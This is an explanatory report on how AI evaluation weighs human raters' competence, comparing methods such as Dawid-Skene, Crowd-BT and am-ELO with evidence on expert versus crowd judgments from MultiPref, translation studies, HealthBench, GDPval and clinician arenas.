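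Someone also has to write the answer key, but the questions for which developers most need human judgment often have no answer key. A developer can test whether raters notice a wrong dose but can't easily test whether they recognise a well-judged explanation of a prognosis. The test pairs also have to come from the same field as the real pairs and be about as hard. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" even in its original setting.

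### Inferring competence from agreement

Statisticians can also estimate competence without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where several doctors might record different answers from the same patient and nobody knew which was true. Their method needs several raters to label each item, and then proceeds as follows:

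1. Make a first guess at the correct label for each item, for instance from the share of raters who chose it.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and calculate each rater's error rates, along with how common each label is.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, giving more influence to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

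The method estimates separate error rates for each true label, which allows for bias as well as carelessness. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example that works equally well for medical answers. Suppose that 20 percent of answers are unsafe, and three raters check one of them. Rater 1 flags 75 percent of unsafe answers but also 40 percent of safe ones. Rater 2 flags 65 percent and 30 percent, and rater 3 flags 90 percent and 20 percent. Raters 1 and 2 flag the answer, but rater 3 does not. The two possibilities then have these relative probabilities:

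- Unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Raters 1 and 2 flagged the answer and rater 3 did not, but the answer has only an 11 percent chance of being unsafe. This is partly because most answers are safe. Even if half were unsafe, the chance would be only 34 percent, because raters 1 and 2 often flag safe answers and rater 3 rarely misses an unsafe one.

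The method can go badly wrong when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose eight laypeople and two pharmacists judge 100 pairs of answers about drugs. Everyone chooses the right answer on 70 pairs, but on the other 30 only the pharmacists do. If the method's first guess is the majority's choice, the laypeople appear to be right every time and the pharmacists 70 percent of the time, when the reverse is true. The method then gives the laypeople more influence in the next round, and it ends up more confident in the 30 wrong answers than a simple vote would have been.

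A developer can't detect the mistake from the votes alone. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the method also can't separate truth from lies if too many raters deliberately give wrong answers. A developer who uses the method for medical questions therefore needs some pairs with known answers, or a first guess that relies on the pharmacists.

### Adding the rater to the Bradley-Terry model

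Usually only one person votes on each conversation in a public arena, so the Dawid-Skene method has no labels to compare. But many people vote on the same models, and researchers have extended the Bradley-Terry formula to use this overlap.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which gives each rater k a reliability η, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference:

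P(k prefers A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A).

If η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. If η is 0.5, the rater is choosing at random and the vote has no effect on the ranking. If η is 0, the model counts the vote as a vote for the other option. The fitting procedure estimates the reliabilities and the strengths together.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues simulated 100 raters who made 4,000 comparisons among 100 objects with known scores. They then measured what share of all pairs of objects each method put in the correct order:

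| Raters' average reliability | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting all raters at first | Crowd-BT, testing each rater first on five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

When most raters were wrong, Crowd-BT produced an almost perfectly reversed ranking, even worse than the ordinary model's. Five pairs with known answers per rater were enough to fix this. However, bad raters were easy to correct in the simulation because each rater's error rate was the same on every pair. Real people who are wrong about drug doses may be right about side effects, so reversing all their votes would not help.

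On real data, Crowd-BT did only slightly better than the ordinary model. Paid raters compared 491 documents by reading difficulty, making 12,728 comparisons. At the best settings, Crowd-BT put 69.8 percent of pairs in the correct order, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. Most of these raters were already good, so there was little to correct.

Researchers still use Crowd-BT as a baseline. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares it with newer models that estimate how noisy each rater is, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) applies it to panels of AI judges.

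Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, tried a related model on votes from Chatbot Arena. They gave each voter an ability θ, which multiplies the gap between two models' strengths:

P(k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(a − b))).

If a voter with θ = 1 would choose the stronger model 75 percent of the time, a voter with θ = 2 would choose it 90 percent of the time and one with θ = 0.5, 63 percent. A voter with a negative θ tends to prefer the weaker model.

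The data came from about 13,000 network addresses and 33,000 conversations, or roughly two and a half votes per address. That is too few to estimate a person's ability, so Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes. This left 42 voters and 4,321 votes, about 13 percent of the total. Accounting for voters' ability improved the prediction of votes slightly, raising the AUC (a standard accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.750 to 0.758, but barely changed the model ranking.

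The model was better at detecting sabotage. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the votes of up to half of the voters, for instance by reversing them, it identified those voters with about 90 percent accuracy. This could help protect an arena from spam and manipulation, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a pharmacist from a layperson.

Liu and colleagues prove that the model's ability score measures a voter's agreement with the overall ranking. The votes alone don't determine which end of that ranking is the top, because reversing all the scores and all the abilities fits the data equally well. Without a constraint to prevent this, repeated fits gave rankings in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most voters judge responsibly. They also propose excluding voters with low ability and rewarding those with high ability, which on a medical arena might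 mean paying people to agree with a mistaken majority.

This kind of weighting model can penalise careful experts even when the overall ranking is correct. Suppose the stronger of two AI models gives the better answer 75 percent of the time. An expert who judges every answer perfectly will vote for the weaker model in a quarter of comparisons. A voter who simply likes the stronger model's style may choose it 90 percent of the time, and would then get a higher ability score than the expert.

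Both models also give each voter a single number, although competence depends on the subject. A cardiologist might be right 90 percent of the time about hearts and 60 percent about contracts. If half her votes are on each subject, her overall accuracy is 75 percent, which gives a weight of 1.10. That is half the weight her votes on hearts should get and more than twice the weight her votes on contracts should get. Separate weights for each field would solve this, but they require many more votes per person, and the 357 clinicians on MedArena cast fewer than five each on average.

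A more practical option is to estimate one weight per group, such as physicians rating answers to medical questions. An arena could show a few hundred physicians and laypeople the same pairs of responses, where the better response is already known, and set each group's weight by its accuracy. These weights would miss differences between individual physicians, but they would be much more stable than individual weights and would not depend on agreement with the crowd.

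### What public leaderboards do

Arena, MedArena, SciArena and the research company Prolific have all described how they rank models, and none mentions giving more weight to voters who have shown better judgment.

*RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's rating method, uses a formula with no term for the voter, so every vote counts equally. The formulas that Zhao and colleagues use for SciArena and that MedArena uses also count every vote equally. Outsiders could not weight votes by voter in the Arena data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), because those data do not identify voters.

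Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, has a leaderboard that weights results from about 500 participants to match the US population. This makes the ranking more representative of what Americans prefer, but it would not give a pharmacist's judgment about methotrexate extra weight. Scale's Showdown separates votes by profession, which is different from giving better judges more weight.

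Arenas have reasons to keep votes equal besides the lack of data. A rule of one vote each is easy to understand and avoids disputes about who deserves more weight. If weights depended on past agreement, a company could build up trusted accounts by voting with the majority, then use them to promote its own model.

A deeper objection is that people who disagree may want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single quality score can systematically misrepresent users who favour different kinds of model behaviour. A model that estimates voters' reliability from their agreement with each other makes this worse, because it treats a minority taste as a lack of skill. If most voters like long answers, a physician who prefers short ones will seem unreliable, even if she catches every dosing error.

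## Do experts and crowds pick different winners?

Giving experts more weight can change a ranking only if they judge differently from other people. Unlike Scale Showdown, the public 2024 dataset MultiPref has both groups' verdicts on the same answers. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six AI models. Two crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and two screened experts compared each pair on a five-point scale.

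### How often the two groups disagree

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref to compare the verdicts of experts and crowdworkers. The two experts on an item gave different verdicts 50.1 percent of the time, which left no majority, so the results depend heavily on the rule for settling splits. When Jha counted every split as a tie, experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 2.5 percent of items. When a split went to answer A if either rater had chosen it, the figure was 29.8 percent.

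The main analysis avoids the problem by keeping only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these items. They picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent, or about 265 items, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. Jha regards 9.2 percent as a minimum, because keeping only items on which raters agreed probably favors easy ones.

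However, some of these reversals would happen even if expertise made no difference. Suppose all four raters came from the same group, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of choosing the more popular answer. When the raters within each pair agreed, the two pairs would still pick opposite winners 11 percent of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68²). MultiPref has only two experts per item, so it can't be used to measure how often one pair of experts would contradict another.

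Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, suggests that different groups of raters disagree quite often. One group was the benchmark's own authors and the other was recruited experts, so neither was an ordinary crowd. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, their verdicts differed 30.5 percent of the time, and they named opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. Jha's results show that hiring different people changes many individual labels, but they don't show that expertise is the reason.

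### Why the ranking did not change

Despite these disagreements, the experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. When experts replace the crowd, a model loses some comparisons and gains others, and most of these changes cancel out.

Jha warns against expecting the same result from a longer leaderboard. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap ranks if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. One pair of models was 0.8 points apart and had a 38 percent chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items, the ranking of the six models changed 28 percent of the time.

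Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps is

Φ(−2.2/2.6) ≈ 0.199.

Treating the nine neighbouring pairs as independent then reproduces Jha's estimate of the chance that at least one pair swaps:

1 − (1 − 0.199)⁹ ≈ 0.86.

With twenty models, the chance is above 99.9 percent. These estimates assume that the shifts are normally distributed and independent across models, and that they would be as large on a longer leaderboard. The estimates are based on only six models, which is very few. Jha also assumes that models are evenly spaced, but models on real leaderboards tend to cluster, which makes swaps more likely.

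A swap between two models ranked next to each other may not matter much to someone choosing a model. Arena's top two models were so close in November 2026 that a change of voters could easily reverse them. A change of raters would be very unlikely to close the largest gap on Jha's leaderboard, which was 11.1 points. But a developer who trains a reward model on individual labels can't count on errors cancelling out as they can in a leaderboard.

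### Automated graders agree more with the crowd

Jha also had three openly available language models grade a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only the items on which a model gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Grader | Agreed with crowdworkers | Agreed with experts | Reversed its choice when the answers swapped places |
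|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 23.7% |

All three agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The evidence is weaker on the measure Jha chose in advance, which used every item. The gaps on that measure were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero.

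Nobody knows why the graders lean this way. Jha first blamed noisy labels, but in that case the most consistent grader should have shown the largest gap, and it showed the smallest. The graders' training data may have come mostly from crowdworkers, which could also explain the lean, but Jha could not check this. A company that says its grader agrees with humans should specify which humans and what output format the grader used. When Jha changed only the format, one grader agreed with its own earlier verdicts on just 47.2 percent of 500 items.

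### Checking raters against known answers

None of this shows that the experts were right when they disagreed with the crowd. MultiPref has no answer key, and an expert can dislike a correct answer because it is dull or too simple. To find out who is right, researchers need a check that doesn't depend on either group's opinion.

Raters' accuracy can be checked when the task is to recognise AI-written articles, because the researchers know who wrote them. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), frequent users identified 92.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the human ones. Four people with little such experience identified 56.7 percent and wrongly flagged 52.5 percent, which is hardly better than guessing. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words AI overuses. The frequent users had learned this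 through practice, and checking their degrees would not have revealed this skill.

People who claim expertise can be no more accurate than those who don't. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5 percent of the time, and other crowdworkers 69.0 percent. Local students with a background in English language were right 80.8 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform did not make clear what it meant by expertise in English.

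Real experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. Even when the error was four points, they caught only 55 percent.

The main worry about crowds is that they mistake confidence for accuracy. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and asked about 70 crowdworkers to compare the imitations with ChatGPT. The crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the training lowered the larger model's score on a set of factual questions from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had mainly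 taught the models to sound like ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent.

The crowdworkers did not judge those factual questions, so Gudibande and colleagues can't show that the particular answers people liked were wrong. They also had no expert raters, so they could only suggest that experts would have done better.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowdworkers' error checks with their own on the same answers. They instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the researchers' advantage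 probably came from taking more care rather than from specialist knowledge.

Even careful lay raters may miss errors in medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians assess AI answers to 150 questions from a health website. Members of the public then rated a selection of these answers alongside answers by doctors, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI answers that the physicians had judged inaccurate about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were often willing to follow the inaccurate advice.

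This is worrying, but the study used the physicians' opinions as the answer key, so it can't show whether physicians are right. "Low accuracy" was also a broad label that covered even an answer that one physician called accurate and three rated "maybe".

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three newer models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. But the physicians scored accuracy, completeness and possible harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. The groups might have differed less if they had scored the same qualities.

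### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem years before chatbots became popular. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators and crowdworkers score the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. These are some of their average scores for translations from English into German:

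| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals placed all three human translations above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked two machine translations above one of the human ones, a paraphrase that linguists had made by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think the crowdworkers preferred literal translations because literal translations are easier to check. The professionals' highest and lowest averages were also 1.84 points apart, compared with 0.46 for the crowdworkers.

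For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals put both human translations at the top.

Because the scale was the same, most of the difference probably comes from the raters. The comparison is imperfect because each sentence got three professional ratings and only one from the crowd. A separate group of professionals who marked individual errors also ranked the human translations first. That supports the result, although it only shows agreement among professionals.

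Later work suggests that a better procedure can make up for some of raters' lack of training. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that a simpler method of marking errors and scoring translations was as good as the detailed one Freitag and colleagues used, and did not need highly trained raters. But translators using the simpler method marked more than twice as many errors as a group of experienced annotators did, so the choice of rater probably still matters.

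Researchers still hire professionals when machine translations are nearly as good as human ones. For English-to-Russian translation, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) selected 13 professional translators through tests and interviews. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) employed 35 professional translators and 82 other Russian speakers with strong English, and used the professionals' judgments as the standard.

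Being a native speaker is not always enough to judge translations as an expert would, either. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), which covers a language spoken in northeast India, two trained raters agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.67), but an untrained native speaker barely agreed with the linguistic expert (0.13). The study used only three raters and 50 sentences, so the low agreement could reflect one person's habits.

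### When the question is a matter of taste

Experts and the public can also pick opposite winners when neither is wrong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers from leading US writing programmes to imitate famous authors. 28 readers with the same kind of training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the results without knowing who had written them.

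When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, choosing the AI excerpt about 27 percent of the time (an odds ratio of 0.13). The general readers chose the AI excerpt about 57 percent of the time (an odds ratio of 1.82), so the winner on a leaderboard would have depended on which group voted.

The two groups agreed on the winner after the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The trained readers chose the AI excerpt 58 percent of the time and the general readers 70 percent. The training removed clichés and other signs of AI writing that the trained readers disliked and the general readers didn't seem to mind. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also found that both groups preferred AI writing after such training, with no significant difference between them.

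The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, although none judged their own. They may have been better at recognising good prose, or they may have favoured the style their programmes teach. A publisher of literary fiction might want their opinion in either case, but a company making a writing assistant for the public has good reason to ask ordinary readers.

### When non-experts come close

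Expertise seems to matter less when raters apply written rules to a text that contains everything they need. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all PhD students, repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech was about taxes. They sorted the texts themselves and compared some of their answers with those of the original raters or of subject specialists. They found no systematic sign that they disagreed with these people more than with one another.

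The comparison covered only five of the 14 studies, and PhD students in political science are not really laypeople, though they had no special knowledge of most of the topics. The 165 crowdworkers who did the same tasks agreed with the students much less. Clearer instructions also helped. On one task, they raised chance-corrected agreement among the three students from about 0.27 to 0.64.

Crowdworkers can do well too if researchers screen them and combine their answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to identify hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They kept six of eight recruits after a qualification test and split the judgment into two yes-or-no questions. An expert separately labelled 120 of the comments and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 percent of them, and on 96.3 percent of those where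 the crowd was unanimous. For a task like this, a developer could send an expert only the comments that crowdworkers disagreed on.

In other cases, the two groups prefer the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated AI answers to mental health questions above answers written by therapists. These ratings don't show that the AI advice worked better. Both groups also had reservations about relying on it.

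*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found that crowdworkers judged empathy poorly, though the task may not seem to need experts. Three experts in communication, several crowdworkers and three AI models assessed 200 conversations in which one person tried to comfort another. The experts agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did, and the AI models' judgments were closer to the experts' than the crowdworkers' were. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who don't write highly empathic messages may also fail to recognise them, and point to earlier studies in which most people, when asked to write a comforting message, produced only a moderately empathic one.

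## What experts are asked to judge: overall preference or stated criteria

A pharmacist who reads the two methotrexate answers can say which one she prefers and whether either would harm the patient. These judgments can differ, because she might prefer the more thorough answer even if both contain a dangerous error. Clinicians on MedArena choose only an overall preference, and they explained fewer than one vote in ten. In other tests, experts judge by stated criteria, usually a rubric that lists what gains or loses an answer points.

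### HealthBench: points for each criterion

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, most of which a language model generated with guidance from physicians. The tested model writes the next reply in each conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a later collection of medical tests, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies.

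Each conversation has its own rubric. Criteria with positive points describe what a good reply contains, and criteria with negative points describe mistakes. An automated grader decides which criteria a reply meets, so the physicians choose what counts but do not read most of the replies. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, explains the scoring:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available.

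Suppose a physician wrote the following rubric for the methotrexate question. Model A gives the friendly answer with the daily dose, and Model B gives the plain answer with the weekly dose.

| Criterion | Points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the drug once a week | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lists side effects to watch for | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Mentions regular blood tests | +5 | 0 | 0 |
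| Uses clear, plain language | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says to take the drug every day | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| **Total (24 available)** | | **−1** | **13** |
| **Score** | | **−0.04** | **0.54** |

The correct answer wins easily, but the result depends on what else is on the list. If the physician added 20 points for advice about alcohol, infections, vaccines and storage, and Model A covered all of it, A would score 19/44, or 0.43, and B would score 13/44, or 0.30. The dangerous answer would win again, because adding all the points into one total lets helpful extras make up for a serious error.

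This could matter in practice, since 39 percent of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness and 33 percent accuracy. Another 16 percent concern context, such as asking for missing information, 8 percent communication, and 4 percent following instructions.

Physicians who wrote their own replies without AI scored 0.13 on average. With help from OpenAI's models of April 2025 they scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI itself noted that doctors don't usually write chat-style answers to medical questions. The higher scores don't make the models better doctors, because a doctor may tell a patient the two things that matter most and leave out eight others on the rubric.

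A model with a good average score can still give unreliable replies. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower than average performance, and that models remain unreliable in emergencies and when they need to ask for more information.

HealthBench's Consensus subset can be used to examine particular failures. It has 34 criteria for critical behaviours, such as sending a patient to emergency care, and several physicians validated them. In the original study, the error rates were 8 percent for OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An Inspect Evals run of the same three models on 250 conversations found error rates of 19 to 22 percent. Such an error rate is more useful to a hospital than an overall score, but the two runs differ too much for either set of rates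 to be reliable on its own.

### A successor for clinicians' own tasks

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on work that clinicians bring to them. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between physicians and AI models, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system. The physicians came from 50 countries and 26 specialties. The tasks fall into three groups: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research.

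Physicians again wrote a rubric for each task, and other physicians reviewed the material in several stages. OpenAI also added a length adjustment to the main score, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the test as part of a larger set. The adjustment addresses part of the problem in the methotrexate example, where the dangerous answer won by covering more topics. But a short answer can still make up for an error by earning other points.

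The comparison with physicians is also fairer than in the first version. OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 still beat them when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. It scored 0.590, the best published result at the time.

OpenAI had an interest in this result because it launched the test and the winning product together. *MDIA* warns about this kind of conflict and says that the scores can't replace trials with clinicians. OpenAI also uses physicians' feedback to improve its models. It says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies and that their comments become rubrics. If these rubrics resemble the test's, OpenAI's models may have an advantage, just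 as Scale's customers' models may have one on Scale's tests.

### GDPval: one verdict on a whole piece of work

A rubric is hard to write for a sales presentation or a stage plan, where quality depends on how the parts fit together. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts for an overall verdict on work like this. Their test, also from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and they published 220 of the tasks. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. They had at least 4 years of experience (14 on average) and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. A typical task takes a professional seven hours.

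Each task comes with a piece of work by a human expert. Other experts from the same occupation see the request and the source files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, with three graders judging each of the model's three attempts. A comparison took over an hour on average.

Even with this much care, the experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert's work in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

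The experts also gave detailed reasons for their overall preferences. Claude came first and was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, such as correct calculations and carefully following instructions. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, and Claude lost most often because it had not followed instructions. A firm that can fix the layout itself but can't easily check the calculations might therefore prefer GPT-5.

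Claude's results also varied widely by file type. It won 14 percent of comparisons on plain text, against 22 percent for GPT-5, but 46 percent on PDFs and 48 percent on PowerPoint presentations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Attractive documents may have swayed the experts, but the jobs that produce slides also differ from those that produce plain text.

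An experiment with GPT-5 is better evidence that presentation matters. Over half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work and its layout, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from better content, since the instructions also covered correctness. An expert is right to mark down a report full of black squares, which no client would accept, but the win rate doesn't show whether a report lost because of a fault like this or because of a wrong total.

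The comparisons were not perfectly blind either, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

Models have improved a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses GDPval's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The ranking comes from blind pairwise comparisons, but Artificial Analysis doesn't name the judges on the leaderboard. The scores are also relative to another AI model, set at 1600 points, so they don't show how often today's models beat a professional.

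OpenAI now has an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but outsiders can't check this result.

### Clinicians who gave both kinds of judgment

HealthBench and GDPval use different tasks and different experts, so comparing their results can't show whether overall preferences fail to reflect safety problems. Testing that requires the same experts to judge the same answers both by overall preference and against stated criteria.

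On MOOVE, a website led by clinicians, a clinician sees two answers from unnamed models, picks the better one and scores each from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A score of −1 means the answer has notable problems and could mislead, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 preferences from more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries, along with over 376,000 scores. They counted every score of −1 or −2 as a failure.

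They then ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. These are the top four and bottom two of the 12 models in their main table:

| Rank by preference | Model | Strength | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
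| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

These strengths predict that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over DeepSeek-Chat about 60 percent of the time, although GPT-OSS's harmlessness failure rate was more than three times as high. A hospital choosing by the preference ranking alone would have picked the model with the most harmlessness failures in the table.

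However, the models did not answer the same questions. Each specialty chose models that suited its work, and models that can read images got more of the hard image cases. On heart tracings (ECGs), 89.9 percent of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5 percent in endocrinology. GPT-4o failed on more than half of the ECG questions it answered, which partly explains its high rate of accuracy failures. GPT-OSS answered no ECG questions, so images can't explain its 18.0 percent rate, but it may have faced harder written questions than DeepSeek-Chat did.

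The paper's figures are also inconsistent. One chart shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation across the 12 models in the table is only about −0.06. The −0.61 is ambiguous too, because it means that preferred models failed less often if the chart uses the models' strengths, but more often if it uses their ranks, where 1 is the best.

Another table splits the answers by question length and gives harmlessness failure rates of 22 percent for short questions and 37 percent for long ones. These rates are hard to reconcile with the main table, where no model has a rate above 18.0 percent. The safest reading is that clinicians' preferences were only weakly related to a model's harmlessness in these data. The data don't support the stronger claim that clinicians preferred the more harmful models.

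The individual votes are better evidence, because they compare two answers to the same question. For each vote, Elhassan and colleagues subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score:

Δ = score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer.

The contradiction rate is the share of votes in which Δ is negative, meaning that the clinician chose the answer that he or she had rated as worse. The non-informativeness rate also includes the votes in which Δ is zero. They calculated both from about 5,200 votes with complete data:

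| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated the same | Rated worse (contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful, they chose it 93 percent of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 46 percent of the votes carried no positive signal about harmlessness, but nearly all of these were ties, and two safe answers should tie.

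Even this result may overstate how well the votes match the scores, because the same person gave both. People who like an answer tend to score it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Scores from a second clinician who had not voted might have contradicted the votes more often.

### Did style matter more than safety?

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers best predicted the votes. They fitted separate statistical models to different groups of features and measured each one's fit with a pseudo-R²:

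R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of a model with no features).

A value of 0 means that the features don't help predict the votes, and higher values mean a better fit. Accuracy and harmlessness scores gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which Elhassan and colleagues call surface features, gave 0.588. Signs of caution, such as refusing to answer or telling the patient to seek care, gave 0.0002. All features together gave 0.731.

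They conclude that surface features outweigh safety, but the difference is small and the two sets of measures overlap heavily. If they measured separate things, their combined fit would be far higher than 0.731. Adding surface features to the safety scores improves the fit by about 0.18, and adding safety scores to the surface features improves it by about 0.14.

It is also odd to call completeness a surface feature, since an answer about methotrexate is less safe if it leaves out the need for blood tests. A fairer test would separate length and formatting from the clinicians' ratings of completeness.

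To make the ranking safer, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's vote if the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They report that when they refitted the Bradley-Terry model, several more cautious models moved up and some persuasive but weaker ones moved down.

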